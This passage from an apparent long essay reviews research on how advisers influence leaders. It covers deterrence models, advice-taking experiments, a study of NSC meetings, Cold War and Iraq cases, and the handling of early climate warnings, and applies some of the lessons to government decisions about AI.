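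This explains why the president would follow a hawk's advice but not why she would hire a hawk when she could have someone unbiased. Malis's explanation is deterrence, since a foreign rival who expects her to take the hawk's advice is less likely to provoke her. The drawback is that she will sometimes fight when she should not. Malis proves that any departure from a loyal, unbiased appointee that improves deterrence must either make the president's decisions worse or make it harder for voters to tell good presidents from bad ones, or do both.

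An adviser's independence matters because he can threaten a public row. If he resigns, he gives up his influence over later decisions, which is a small sacrifice if the president never listens to him. Voters can therefore take his resignation as a sign that the president wasn't listening. Malis's 2023 draft of the same article contrasts two defence secretaries. William Perry considered resigning when President Clinton overruled him on how fast NATO should expand, but he stayed because Clinton had given him a proper hearing. James Mattis resigned in 2018 when President Trump decided to withdraw troops from Syria, having apparently concluded that he could not change Trump's mind about much.

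A hawkish adviser can also be very loyal. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, labelled his memos to the president "draft recommendations" and, after the president decided, rewrote them to match, so that the record would show no disagreement between the two men. Historians who rely on such memos may badly underestimate how much he disagreed.

Malis compared the model with appointments in 58 countries between 1963 and 2021. Leaders from dovish parties had a defence minister from a hawkish party 24 per cent of the time, whereas leaders from hawkish parties had one from a dovish party only 9 per cent of the time. Leaders from dovish parties also had a defence minister with no party 19 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for leaders from hawkish parties. In the United States, Republicans ran the Defense Department for 17 of the 37 years after 1947 in which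 Democrats held the presidency, while no Democrat ran it under a Republican president.

These patterns fit the model but do not establish that deterrence is the reason for them. In a coalition government, a hawkish party may get the defence ministry because it asked for it. Malis acknowledges this, although the same broad pattern appears in presidential systems. The figures also cover only formal posts, and a president who appoints an independent hawk may still rely mainly on a friend for advice.

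### How people take advice in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that advisers are more honest than the theory predicts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites evidence that people dislike lying even when it carries no penalty. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had people play Crawford and Sobel's game for money. As the theory predicts, advisers conveyed less when their interests differed more from the decision-maker's. But advisers told more of the truth, and decision-makers believed them more, than the theory predicts for people who care only about money.

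Other experiments measure how far advice moves people. Participants estimate a quantity, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. Psychologists calculate the weight of advice as the final estimate minus the first estimate, divided by the advice minus the first estimate. If someone puts a risk at 20 per cent, hears 60 from an adviser and settles on 32, the weight is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means the participant fully adopted it.

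The average weight that participants in these studies give to advice is usually between 0.2 and 0.4, partly because many of them do not change their estimates at all. Someone with no reason to think herself better informed than the adviser should give his estimate a weight of about 0.5, and more if he is a real expert. So people generally use advice too little, even when the adviser has no stake in the answer.

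Power seems to make this worse. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (Kelly See and colleagues, 2011) combined experiments with a survey in which co-workers rated how readily people took advice. More powerful people took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In one experiment, participants whom the researchers made to feel powerful also gave less accurate final answers.

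It is hard to know how far these experiments apply to a president. Feeling powerful for a few minutes in a laboratory is not much like holding office, and participants usually have at least a rough idea of the answers to the questions. A minister who knows nothing about virology may have no initial estimate to favour over an expert's. Still, the experiments suggest that an official is more likely to give too little weight to an expert she has just met than too much.

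### When nobody knows the answer

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser knows how severe the epidemic will be, and in Malis's, the defence secretary knows whether fighting is right. Migrow and colleagues allow advisers to be unsure, but everyone in their model knows how reliable each adviser is. Both assumptions fail under deep uncertainty, when the adviser does not know the truth and nobody can say how reliable he is.

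This weakens the argument for choosing advisers who share the official's aims. Shared aims make an adviser willing to tell her everything he believes. But if he is working from the wrong model, she gets a detailed and sincere account of something false, and his loyalty may make matters worse by giving her confidence in it.

An official also cannot easily tell bias from disagreement about the facts. One adviser may rate the risk of an AI catastrophe as high because he wants strict regulation, and another because he has a different view of how AI systems will develop. If she treats the second as biased, she will discount his estimate and miss the part of his reasoning she needed to hear.

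The lack of a track record is the biggest problem for Calvert's argument. In the example, the sceptic's warning was persuasive because he said "act" in only 2 per cent of safe cases. If he had said it in 10 per cent of them, his warning would have raised the official's belief to 31 per cent instead of 69, and she would not have acted. She would need to have seen him judge dozens of safe cases to tell these rates apart. For an event that has never happened, she may have seen none. The correlation between advisers' errors is just as hard to estimate when nobody has yet found out which advisers were wrong.

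An adviser can partly avoid these problems by offering evidence that someone else can check. Economists distinguish this from cheap talk because the adviser can withhold such evidence but cannot make it up. The official may be unable to judge a forecast about AI, but she can ask a second specialist to repeat a test. Migrow and colleagues cite a result by Che and Kartik (2009) that an adviser who starts with different beliefs from the official's may work harder to find checkable evidence, because he needs it to persuade her. This gives her a reason to keep an adviser who sees the facts differently.

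## Whether advisers change decisions

Models like those of Calvert and Malis can explain why a president might sensibly follow a biased adviser, but not how often presidents do. That is hard to measure because leaders choose their advisers. If a president who wants a war appoints hawks, they recommend war, and war follows, he might have started it without them. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale with Fukushima, where the plant's superintendent had usually already reached the same conclusion as Kan's advisers.

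*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) uses records of American presidents' meetings to test three views of who shapes group decisions. According to one, the leader model, decisions follow the leader's dispositions. The leader appoints the advisers, decides who attends a meeting and can ignore their advice, and may even invite a token dissenter to give the appearance of debate. According to another, the adviser model, advisers' dispositions shape decisions through the counsel they give, because leaders often do not know what kind of situation they face or how to respond.

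The remaining view is that individual traits make no overall difference to decisions. Some scholars think this because the balance of power between countries leaves any government little choice. Others think group discussion is too complicated for anyone to predict the result from the people in the room.

Jost and colleagues disagree with the old saying about bureaucracies that where you stand depends on where you sit. If an adviser's opinions came entirely from his job, it would hardly matter who got the job, but they point out that Alexander Haig was a much more hawkish secretary of state than Cyrus Vance.

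### Measuring hawks from a distance

The researchers collected records of 2,685 foreign-policy meetings between 1947 and 1988, nearly all attended by the president. Of these, 791 were formal meetings of the National Security Council (NSC), which brings together the president's main foreign and defence officials. The other 1,894 were informal, and some involved only the president and one adviser. The researchers divided the records into 104,504 speech acts by 1,134 speakers. A speech act is everything one person says before somebody else speaks.

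To test the adviser model, the researchers needed to know how hawkish each speaker was. They used a 1976 survey of Americans who worked on or had influence over foreign policy, because judging hawkishness from the meetings and then using it to explain the same debates would have been circular. Fifteen of the survey's questions measured hawkishness, such as whether one country's fall to communism would soon lead to others. The researchers modelled how the answers of 2,119 respondents varied with their age, sex, education, party, and military or diplomatic service, then applied the model to the same facts about the people in the meetings to estimate how hawkish they were.

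Being a military officer raised estimated hawkishness by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a doctorate lowered it by 0.09. Republicans scored 0.18 higher than Democrats. The researchers adjusted this gap for senior officials who served in earlier years, because the Democrats were the more hawkish party under Truman.

The estimates are rough. The appendix to *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.53 between predicted and actual scores for respondents not used to train the model. The model scored ardent hawks and ardent doves too close to the middle. It also had little data on older people, since only 3 per cent of the respondents were born before 1910, compared with 43 per cent of the speakers. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller than it is, so they give more reason to doubt a finding of no effect than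 a finding of a large effect.

Coders then listed the decisions made at each meeting. They counted a decision only if the president approved it and it could have had visible consequences, so a request for further study did not count. They classed 702 of the 950 decisions about adversaries as conflictual, such as making a threat or raising military spending, and 248 as cooperative, such as offering talks. Some decisions affected two parties in opposite ways, such as supplying arms to the Chinese Nationalists, which was cooperative towards them and conflictual towards the Chinese Communists.

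### What happened in the meetings

These presidents mostly did more in meetings than announce decisions they had already made, since about a third of their contributions were requests for counsel. Advisers disagreed with somebody in 15 per cent of their speech acts, and 64 per cent of the 258 meetings in the sample included some debate. There was less dissent under Johnson and Nixon, which fits what historians have written about both men.

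Hawkish advisers talked more about threats and violence, while dovish advisers talked more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. In a separate sample of 425 meetings, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th. On average, advisers recommended what one would expect from their backgrounds, although Calvert's argument implies that a hawk who urges restraint may be unusually persuasive.

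Decisions also varied with the advisers. For each meeting, Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' hawkishness scores, giving more weight to those who spoke more. The expected number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish group of advisers in the data as with the most dovish. The researchers held constant the president's own hawkishness, the topics on the agenda and the number of people from each department.

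No president could realistically choose between those two extremes, but the estimates also apply to smaller changes. The statistical model multiplies the expected number of conflictual decisions by e^(2.98 × the change in the average score), so a rise of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.35. Meetings produced 0.26 conflictual decisions on average, so this would mean about nine more in every hundred meetings.

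A single appointment would change the average less. A Republican military officer scores about 0.4 higher than an otherwise similar Democratic civilian with a doctorate. If the officer replaced the civilian in a group of seven who all spoke equally, the group's average would rise by about 0.06 and the expected number of conflictual decisions by 19 per cent. If the advisers caused the decisions, that is a large effect for one appointment.

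The president's own hawkishness had no systematic effect. In some versions of the analysis, dovish presidents made more conflictual decisions, but this was largely because of Dwight Eisenhower, who scored as fairly dovish and made many such decisions. When the researchers left him out, no meaningful relationship remained. They also asked fourteen historians and political scientists to rate six of the presidents, but presidents' hawkishness still did not explain the decisions when the researchers used those ratings.

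This is weak evidence against the leader model, because there were only eight presidents. With so few, one president's quirks or the wars he inherited can hide a real pattern. Foreign governments may also have been more careful around hawkish presidents, giving those presidents fewer occasions to be tough. Jost and colleagues regard the leader and adviser models as complementary. A president who knows what he wants may use advisers only to get it, but depend on their advice the following week.

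### Whether presidents chose the result

Between 82 and 96 per cent of the variation in advisers' hawkishness was within administrations. If presidents simply appointed people like themselves, most of it would be between administrations. The correlation between a president's score and that of his advisers in a meeting was only 0.28. Presidents also choose people for their expertise, their connections or their standing with voters. Barack Obama, for example, made the more hawkish Hillary Clinton his secretary of state.

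The researchers also compared each meeting only with others under the same president (a method called administration fixed effects). This controls for anything about a president that stays the same throughout his time in office, including a general preference for hawkish advisers. The estimated effect of advisers barely changed.

A president might still invite more hawks on days when he intends to be tough. To allow for this, Jost and colleagues ran a test that did not use data from the meetings. For each of 501 months, they averaged the hawkishness of whoever held the top posts, such as secretary of state and secretary of defence, and counted the military disputes involving the United States that began that month. More disputes began when these officials were more hawkish. They again found an effect in a further test that used only the officials who were supposed to attend every NSC meeting.

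These tests are a good response to the objection that presidents chose advisers who already agreed with them, but they are weaker evidence than random assignment would be. A president's views can harden in office, and he may then appoint a tougher defence secretary. Fixed effects control only for what stays constant about a president, so the estimates would wrongly attribute the effect of his change of mind to the new secretary. A hostile move by the Soviet Union could also have led a president both to promote hawks and to make conflictual decisions.

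Much of the evidence also comes from one administration. Eisenhower liked formal meetings, and his meetings account for 417 of the 950 decisions. The data include only four of Ronald Reagan's informal meetings.

### Informal meetings and crises

Advisers' hawkishness mattered much more in some settings than in others. The table shows how the expected number of conflictual decisions changes when the advisers' average hawkishness score rises by 0.1, calculated from the appendix estimates with all the control variables.

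| Decisions included | Estimated change | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All meetings | +35% | +12% to +62% |
| Formal NSC meetings | +60% | +21% to +113% |
| Informal meetings | −3% | −27% to +30% |
| All meetings, without decisions involving the Soviet Union | +26% | −6% to +69% |

The effect disappears in informal meetings, where the president's own hawkishness predicted decisions on one of the study's two measures. The researchers' preferred explanation is that presidents have less control over formal meetings. The law gives certain officials a seat on the NSC, and they can have their departments prepare for a fixed agenda. A president has much more say over who joins a small meeting called at short notice.

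This counts against the view that confidants matter most in private. It does not show that they have no influence there, because informal meetings produced only a third of the decisions and the confidence interval is wide. A confidant might also change a president's mind about something unrelated to hawkishness, and a friend who persuaded him over dinner would probably leave no record to analyse.

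The results for crises are less clear. About a third of the meetings took place during an international crisis. A rise of 0.1 in the advisers' average score went with 62 per cent more conflictual decisions outside crises, but only 6 per cent more during them. Jost and colleagues call the evidence for a difference weak, because it disappears when they subtract cooperative decisions from conflictual ones. Still, people who write about inner circles tend to pick famous crises, which may be poor examples of how much advisers usually matter.

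### Experienced advisers and an inexperienced president

The number of conflictual decisions does not measure their quality. Saunders (2017) argued in *No Substitute for Experience* that an experienced team cannot make up for an inexperienced leader, because the leader cannot monitor it properly. She compared the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003, in which many of the same people advised presidents with very different levels of experience. Dick Cheney, for example, was defence secretary during the first war and vice president during the second. George H. W. Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and vice president. His son George W. Bush had almost no experience of foreign policy.

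In October 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the elder Bush asked for a briefing on a plan to attack the Iraqi forces. Cheney and Colin Powell, then the country's most senior military officer, first went over the plan at the Pentagon. They questioned it at length and thought parts of it were unwise. Cheney believed the president had to understand the drawbacks and risks step by step. When Bush heard the plan the next day, he and his national security adviser also asked many questions and concluded that the military was not ready to attack.

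On 4 March 2003, about two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon official briefed President George W. Bush on plans for running the country afterwards. Bush had little to say. The next day he asked General Tommy Franks, who would command the invasion, about the same subject. Franks told him there would be "lord mayors" in the main cities and towns, which seemed to satisfy him. Bush had also asked Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, to confirm that a "humanitarian army" would follow the American troops.

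Saunders thinks that knowledgeable leaders get better advice because advisers who expect hard questions check their assumptions and look for alternatives. Advisers who expect few questions can define the problem to suit themselves. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary in 2003, did this when he planned to topple Saddam Hussein with a small force and left optimistic assumptions about the aftermath untested. Saunders also expects inexperienced leaders to push aside well-known advisers who disagree, as Bush did with Powell, by then secretary of state. Advisers to inexperienced leaders have more reason to make proposals sound certain.

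Better briefing usually won't solve this, because most expertise involves more than knowing the facts. It would work in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the adviser's expertise is a single number and anyone who learns it knows as much as he does. But a president can learn the exact size of the Iraqi army in a minute and still not know what will happen if he disbands it. Saunders uses the political economist Steven Callander's idea that such expertise is not "invertible", meaning that passing on the facts does not turn a layperson into an expert. The president then needs the adviser to tell him what the facts imply, and cannot easily check the answer.

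Two wars are not much evidence, and they differed in more than the president's experience. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made doing nothing about Iraq look more dangerous. The younger Bush had also come to office opposed to nation-building and had chosen advisers who agreed with him. Saunders acknowledges these differences. She adds that by 2007 Bush was questioning his advisers much more and overruled some of them to send extra troops to Iraq. Experience may explain the change, although most presidents would ask more questions if a war were going badly.

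Jost and colleagues found no significant difference in how much hawkish advisers influenced experienced and inexperienced presidents. It also did not matter whether the president was a hawk or a dove himself. They measured experience by comparing each president's years in military, diplomatic or intelligence work with the average for the advisers at each meeting. If inexperience gives advisers more power, hawkish advisers should have moved decisions further under inexperienced presidents. Malis's model implies something similar, because a president with poor judgement has more reason to follow a hawk.

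The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Saunders is concerned with how well leaders judge and reduce a policy's risks, whereas Jost and colleagues measured only the policy's direction. Both Bushes went to war, for example. An experienced president might follow his hawks as often as an inexperienced one but insist that they plan for the aftermath.

Consulting advisers also does not reliably correct a leader's biases. According to *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), three experiments by Kertzer and others found that it did not significantly reduce the hawkish biases people show when deciding alone.

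### Political advice as a veto

Participants in an experiment, unlike presidents, cannot choose their advisers. Redd (2002), in *The Influence of Advisers on Foreign Policy Decision Making*, gave participants a foreign-policy scenario and traced how they used information to reach a choice. Political information and advice affected both how participants processed information and what they chose.

Redd was testing a theory that leaders decide in two stages. According to the theory, leaders quickly discard most of the options and then compare the rest more carefully (Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues, 2005, *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty*). In the first stage, a bad enough score on one criterion rules an option out, however well it does on the others. Researchers can study this by putting the information in a grid on a computer, which records what each participant opens and in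 what order.

Suppose a minister is considering whether to delay a product's release. Her safety adviser gives delay 9 out of 10, and her political adviser gives it 2. If she averages the scores, delay gets 5.5 and might beat the alternatives. But if she first discards any option that scores below 4 politically, the safety adviser's opinion makes no difference, and neither would better evidence from him. *Bureaucrats Versus the Ballot Box in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Christensen and Redd, 2004) found that political evaluations did influence participants in this all-or-nothing way.

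The theory also predicts that the order of advice matters, because a leader who settles for the first acceptable option may never hear about a better one. In practice, the order and setting of advice vary a good deal. Redd (2000), in *The influence of advisers on decision strategies and choice in foreign policy*, recounts that George H. W. Bush, at Texas A&M University in 1995, described how information from his military, political and other advisers had reached him in different ways during the Gulf War.

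### From the use of force to a new technology

Jost and colleagues expect the adviser model to hold only where advisers can disagree without fear of serious punishment and have access to the leader, and where the leader is at least somewhat willing to listen. It should therefore work less well in a personal dictatorship, or for any leader who has stopped listening. These conditions aren't specific to war, and could all hold for a president deciding what to do about a new technology.

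The meeting records do not show whether advisers changed presidents' minds or supplied views on matters the presidents had not thought about. Supplying a view is presumably easier than changing one. Before taking office, most leaders had spent far less time thinking about AI than Cold War presidents had spent thinking about the Soviet Union, and they probably have fewer opinions of their own about it. So advisers should have more influence over AI policy than they had over the use of force.

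But advisers' views on a new technology are harder to predict. Hawkishness is a stable trait, and researchers could estimate it from a person's party and career because people had argued about the use of force for decades. Advisers with no settled view about AI may fall back on firmer views, on China or government regulation for instance. A president who appointed someone for those views could end up with an AI policy that neither of them had thought much about.

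It is also unclear whether formal NSC meetings or informal ones are the better guide to how advisers might influence decisions about AI. The strongest evidence for advisers' influence comes from the NSC, where officials had a right to attend and the backing of their departments. If no department is clearly responsible for a technology, the president has more freedom to decide whom to ask, and the informal meetings may be the closer comparison. In the informal meetings, advisers' hawkishness made no detectable difference after the researchers controlled for the other variables.

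Saunders's point about expertise applies especially to AI, because experience in one field transfers poorly to another. A president who has spent thirty years on foreign policy may know what to ask a general but not what to ask an AI researcher. If an adviser tells him that a model has failed a safety test, he needs to ask what the test measured and whether the failure can be fixed. If he doesn't know to ask, the adviser will decide how much the result matters.

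## How advisers filter outside expertise, and whether procedures help

Before a scientific finding reaches a president, several people have usually decided how much of it he needs to hear. Even if they are all honest, they can leave out the part that matters most to his decision. The American government's handling of carbon dioxide in the 1970s is a good example because enough memos and letters survive to trace how findings were passed on. Nobody in government then could know how much the world would warm, so it is fairer to ask whether officials got the information they needed to judge the risk than whether they judged it correctly.

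### Whether anyone asks the question

An expert's finding is unlikely to affect a decision unless someone in government asks a question that it answers. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, asked about carbon dioxide early. In a September 1969 memo quoted by PBS, he wrote that it was clearly a problem. He also sent the White House's science office a note asking whether to get involved.

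The government's energy agency was slower. In March 1975 the physicist Michael MacCracken complained to a colleague that scientists at the agency were paying too little attention to carbon dioxide. According to the American Institute of Physics's *Climate Change in the 70s*, he thought the agency and the electricity companies were promoting American coal in response to the energy crises. People whose job was to promote coal had little reason to ask how burning it would affect the climate. In March 1977 the agency finally held a workshop on the question in Miami Beach, where participants agreed that the effects could be unprecedented and that much of the research was too small in scale to give answers in time.

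Scientists can also hold back without anyone in government asking them to. AIP's *Climate Change Science in the 1970s* quotes a scientist named Elliott, who thought no politician would support drastic measures while there were no alternative fuels. He may have been right, but a scientist who believes this has a reason to suggest only mild measures, and if he does, his belief about politicians isn't tested.

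### Which department answers

When an official does ask, the department that answers affects what she learns and how certain it sounds. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) used 5,404 memos and remarks from meetings to study what advisers told American presidents in 61 Cold War crises in which the president considered using force. He sorted 475 passages by hand according to whether they dealt with an adversary's military strength or its politics, such as how much support its government had. He then trained a program to sort the rest, and in tests it agreed with his own sorting 88 per cent of the time. He measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable".

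State Department officials talked more about politics than other advisers did. They also sounded less sure, with uncertain words making up 5.6 per cent of what they said, compared with 5.0 per cent for everyone else. The gap was wider when each group discussed its own subject. State Department officials discussing politics used about 38 per cent more uncertain words than defence officials and military chiefs discussing military matters, although the margin of error was large.

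Schub's main explanation is that political facts, such as a population's willingness to keep fighting, are harder to find out than military facts, such as the presence of missiles, which a spy plane can photograph. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, but a senior diplomat warned President Johnson that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

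The departments differed much less in what they recommended. In 28 of the 61 crises, the two departments' civilian leaders wanted much the same thing, while Defense was more aggressive in 18 and State in 15. So a president who excludes the diplomats will not reliably get more hawkish advice, but he will hear less about politics. George W. Bush sidelined the State Department before invading Iraq, and he reportedly asked "why aren't they cheering?" when he saw how the people of Basra received the troops.

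Counting words is a crude way to measure doubt, and Schub did not study what presidents did with the advice. Still, an official who mistakes confidence for knowledge will tend to prefer the adviser whose question is easier to answer. This could easily happen with AI, because an economics ministry can give officials figures for investment and new data centres, while specialists who study whether a model would deceive its users have less to measure and more caveats to add.

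### What the summary keeps

The Office of Science and Technology (1970) replied to Moynihan in January, describing "two classes of doom-sayers" with a silent majority in between. One group expected dust in the atmosphere to turn people into "snow-tripping mastodons", and the other expected the sea to rise so far that people would have to grow gills. The writer added that it was important to find out the truth because the potential consequences were so large, and that he was asking a government scientist to look into it.

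Scientists were indeed unsure at the time whether the world was warming or cooling, but Moynihan could not tell from the memo how many held each view or what evidence they had. He might also have concluded that the two dangers cancelled out. Dust falls out of the air soon after people stop producing it, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so anyone planning for the long term had more reason to worry about carbon dioxide.

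Summaries often lose this kind of detail because the people who write them need to get something agreed. Stevens (2011), a criminologist, spent six months in 2009 as a policy adviser at the centre of the British civil service, which he described in *In Whitehall, academic research is far more likely to be used*. He found that his colleagues had huge amounts of evidence, but little of it showed what a policy would cost or achieve, or whom it would affect. They still had to write papers that other departments would accept, so they worked hard on the story in each one. The best slides had "killer charts", which showed two variables at most and left no room for doubt. When Stevens tried to add caveats, his colleagues told him that uncertainty was the enemy of policy-making.

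He also watched officials drop a finding. At a meeting on sentencing, they discussed research on the effects of sending more people to prison and agreed that doing so was not the best use of public money. They left this out of their recommendations because they expected that ministers and special advisers would not welcome it. No minister had rejected the finding, and the officials may have misjudged what ministers would accept. Ministers who read the recommendations could reasonably have assumed that the civil service had found no evidence against imprisoning more people.

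Stevens thinks civil servants do this because being useful to their superiors gets them promoted, and they learn that certainty is more useful than accuracy. He observed only one team, so his account cannot show how common the practice is. But it is consistent with what Australian officials told Haynes and colleagues about avoiding researchers who were not "on our side". The researchers those officials avoided could complain, whereas those whose finding Stevens's colleagues left out would probably never know.

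Caveats can disappear even when a government is preparing for war. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an official review of the intelligence in 2004 and found that the dossier left out the intelligence assessors' warnings that some of their judgements rested on little evidence. Readers could therefore think the evidence was firmer than it was.

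### When experts disagree

A summary can change a decision even if every word of it is true. Suppose three experts put the chance of some harm at 1, 5 and 20 per cent. The harm would cause a loss of 30 units, and a precaution costing 1 unit would halve that loss. On average, the precaution saves 15 units times the probability of the harm, so it is worth taking if that probability is above 1/15, or about 6.7 per cent.

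| What the adviser reports | Probability of harm | Average saving from the precaution | What the official should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median | 5% | 0.75 | Wait |
| The mean | 8.7% | 1.30 | Act |
| The range | 1% to 20% | 0.15 to 3.00 | Unclear |
| "Experts disagree" | None given | Unknown | Unclear |

An official who hears only that experts disagree will probably wait, because waiting is easier, even though her adviser has given her no reason to wait.

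The mean is the better summary if the experts have different models of how the harm could happen and the official has no reason to prefer any of them. Each model then has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the overall probability of harm is the average of the three estimates. The median would still be 5 per cent even if the most worried expert had said 90 per cent instead of 20.

The median is safer if the experts are estimating the same thing from the same evidence. If three engineers use the same tide records and one gets an answer several times higher than the others, that engineer has probably made a mistake. Some forecasters would instead multiply the three experts' odds together and take the cube root, which gives a probability of 4.9 per cent and also favours waiting. The right summary depends on why the experts disagree, and under deep uncertainty they often disagree because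 they use different models.

The official could judge this for herself if the adviser gave her half a page with the three estimates, the reason the highest one is so high, and the 6.7 per cent threshold. She would then see that the decision depends on how likely the third expert's model is to be right. If she thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, she should act as long as she gives the third more than about a 22 per cent chance.

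Whoever decides which experts to invite can also change the mean. Adding two more experts who each say 1 per cent would lower it to 5.6 per cent, and the official would wait. If those two had taken their opinion from the first expert, the official would have changed her decision without learning anything.

The same figures can be used to estimate the value of further research. If a study could identify the right expert before she had to decide, she would buy the precaution only if the third expert was right. She would then be better off by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.30 if she bought it immediately, so she should be willing to pay up to 0.37 for the study. But finding out whether the first expert should have said 2 per cent instead of 1, assuming his model is right, would be worth nothing, because she would wait either way. Jay Hakes, who used to run Jimmy Carter's presidential library,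 makes a similar point about climate research in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Untold History of Climate Science and Politics*. He thinks scientists tended to treat climate change as a reason to study everything they were curious about, although nobody needed exact knowledge of all of it to know what to do.

### Frank Press's memo to President Carter

In July 1977, President Carter's science adviser told him that the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might reach one and a half to two times its pre-industrial level within sixty years, which would warm the world by between 0.5 and 5°C (Press, 1977, *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change*). Press also warned of large-scale crop failures, and wrote that the gas would take a thousand years to clear after people cut back sharply on fossil fuels.

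Press recommended modest steps. He wrote that the state of knowledge did not justify emergency limits on fossil fuels, and that the hypothesis deserved a response "neither complacent nor panicky". He wanted Carter to take carbon dioxide into account in long-term energy strategy, be ready to use more nuclear power, and support research on solar energy and other renewables. He argued for starting early because countries cannot change fuels quickly, so the problem could be out of control by the time its effects became evident, which he expected not long after 2000.

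James Schlesinger, who ran Carter's energy policy and became the first energy secretary a month later, attached a note to the memo. The archive's copy does not include the note, so the note's wording is less certain than the memo's. According to a Guardian report relayed by CleanTechnica's *The 1977 Climate Memo That Could Have Changed The Course Of History* (2022), Schlesinger thought the policy implications were still too uncertain for the President to get involved.

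Schlesinger had a point, since Press's highest figure for warming was ten times his lowest and he did not say which part of the range was most likely. Half a degree would hardly have needed a president's attention. But Press had already admitted the uncertainty and explained that waiting for it to clear up might be dangerous, because precautions might no longer work by then. Schlesinger is not reported to have answered that argument. As in the example of the three experts, a study is worth paying for only if the precaution will still work when the results come in.

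No gatekeeper kept this warning from the president. A stamp on the memo suggests that Carter saw it, and in the *Dr. Frank Press Exit Interview* (1980), Press recalled that Carter usually answered his notes within two or three days and that no staff member diverted them. Schlesinger did not need to change the memo because he could give Carter a reason to set it aside.

The two advisers were also in very different positions. Press had not known Carter before Carter appointed him, and he spent his first months showing the White House what a science adviser was for. Schlesinger had helped create the energy plan that Carter sent to Congress in April, as he describes in the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*. By July, taking carbon dioxide seriously might have meant reopening that plan. Advice is much harder to accept after a decision than before it, whether it comes a few months late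 or, as with scientific advice to British ministers in March 2020, a few days late.

Scientists seem to have understood how much Schlesinger mattered. At a meeting on carbon dioxide after the Energy Department opened, they agreed that someone must brief both him and Press, so that the two could explain the problem to Carter together. One of the scientists, a personal friend of Schlesinger, said she would write to him, and a colleague offered to have the letter drafted.

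It is hard to say whether Schlesinger's note made a difference. Congress created a national climate programme in 1978, and the Energy Department funded research on carbon dioxide, so Press got part of what he wanted. The administration also promoted synthetic fuels and more domestic oil. Carter might have done all this without the note. Loetscher's *A History of Unsustainability* (2022) is harsher about everyone involved and argues that Press's own office organised itself to thwart calls for action as the warnings multiplied.

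### Arranging for someone to disagree

Most proposed remedies try to ensure that a leader hears more than one view. Janis thought groupthink was most likely when the stakes were high, the pressure was great and the group was working in secret. Members of such a group come to feel invulnerable and morally right, and they stop questioning their first assumptions. One of Janis's remedies, described in Pfiffner's *Presidential Decision Making* (2005), was to make one adviser a devil's advocate who systematically criticises what the others agree on.

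A devil's advocate can be easy to discount because everyone knows he is only doing a job. James Thomson, who worked on Asia in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, wrote in 1968 that colleagues treated George Ball this way, although Ball, the second most senior official in the State Department, sincerely opposed the escalation in Vietnam. They let him speak from time to time as the in-house devil's advocate, and then felt they had given the other side a hearing. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that someone who sincerely disagrees makes a group think more widely than someone who plays the part.

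The political scientist Alexander George proposed a more demanding procedure, which he called multiple advocacy. A neutral manager, often the national security adviser, makes sure that people with rival views argue them in front of the leader. George thought these advisers needed similar staff, information and standing as well as different opinions, or the stronger side would win whatever the merits. The manager may give an opinion, but only after presenting everyone else's fairly. Pfiffner notes that if advisers stop trusting the manager to do so, they will find their own back channels to the president.

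Press and Schlesinger fell well short of this, since Press had a small office and Schlesinger was about to run a department. A neutral manager could have sent Schlesinger's note back to Press for a reply, and asked Schlesinger what evidence would be certain enough to change his mind. Even then, Carter would have heard only the views that had survived the earlier stages. Multiple advocacy would not have helped the sentencing research that Stevens's colleagues dropped, unless somebody had included the researchers in the discussion.

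The evidence that such procedures improve decisions comes largely from comparing cases. Pfiffner summarises a well-known comparison between Eisenhower's decision in 1954 not to send ground troops to Vietnam and Johnson's decision to escalate the war in 1965. Eisenhower liked to get everyone with some responsibility for a question in front of him "and listen to them debate". According to a memo by his CIA director, Johnson wanted no more bickering and thought that anyone who did not conform to policy should go. But Johnson's decision was harder, because by 1965 the United States had supported South Vietnam for a decade and pulling out would have meant abandoning an ally.

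### Formal advice and written papers

A formal science adviser has an official post in the White House, which gives outside experts someone there to warn. But presidents decide how much the post matters. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, recalled that the White House science office was strong under Eisenhower and Kennedy. Johnson came to see its university contacts as a source of opposition to the Vietnam War, and Nixon abolished the office. Congress re-created it in 1976, and when Press arrived the next year, he found that other advisers had taken over most of its work.

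Written papers and regular committees are another safeguard. The Butler review criticised how informally Tony Blair's government had made policy on Iraq. A small circle of ministers, officials and military officers did most of the work, and ministers briefed the rest of the cabinet orally. Civil servants had written excellent papers, but the cabinet did not discuss them. Butler thought this made it much harder for ministers outside the circle to contribute their judgement.

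Ministers who receive a paper in advance have time to consult someone else and can compare the paper with what the prime minister tells them. The paper also leaves a record of who knew what. However, Stevens's colleagues wrote papers all the time, and the caveats went missing in those papers. Circulating papers helps most if the researchers can see how the papers describe their work.

### Whether a better process leads to better decisions

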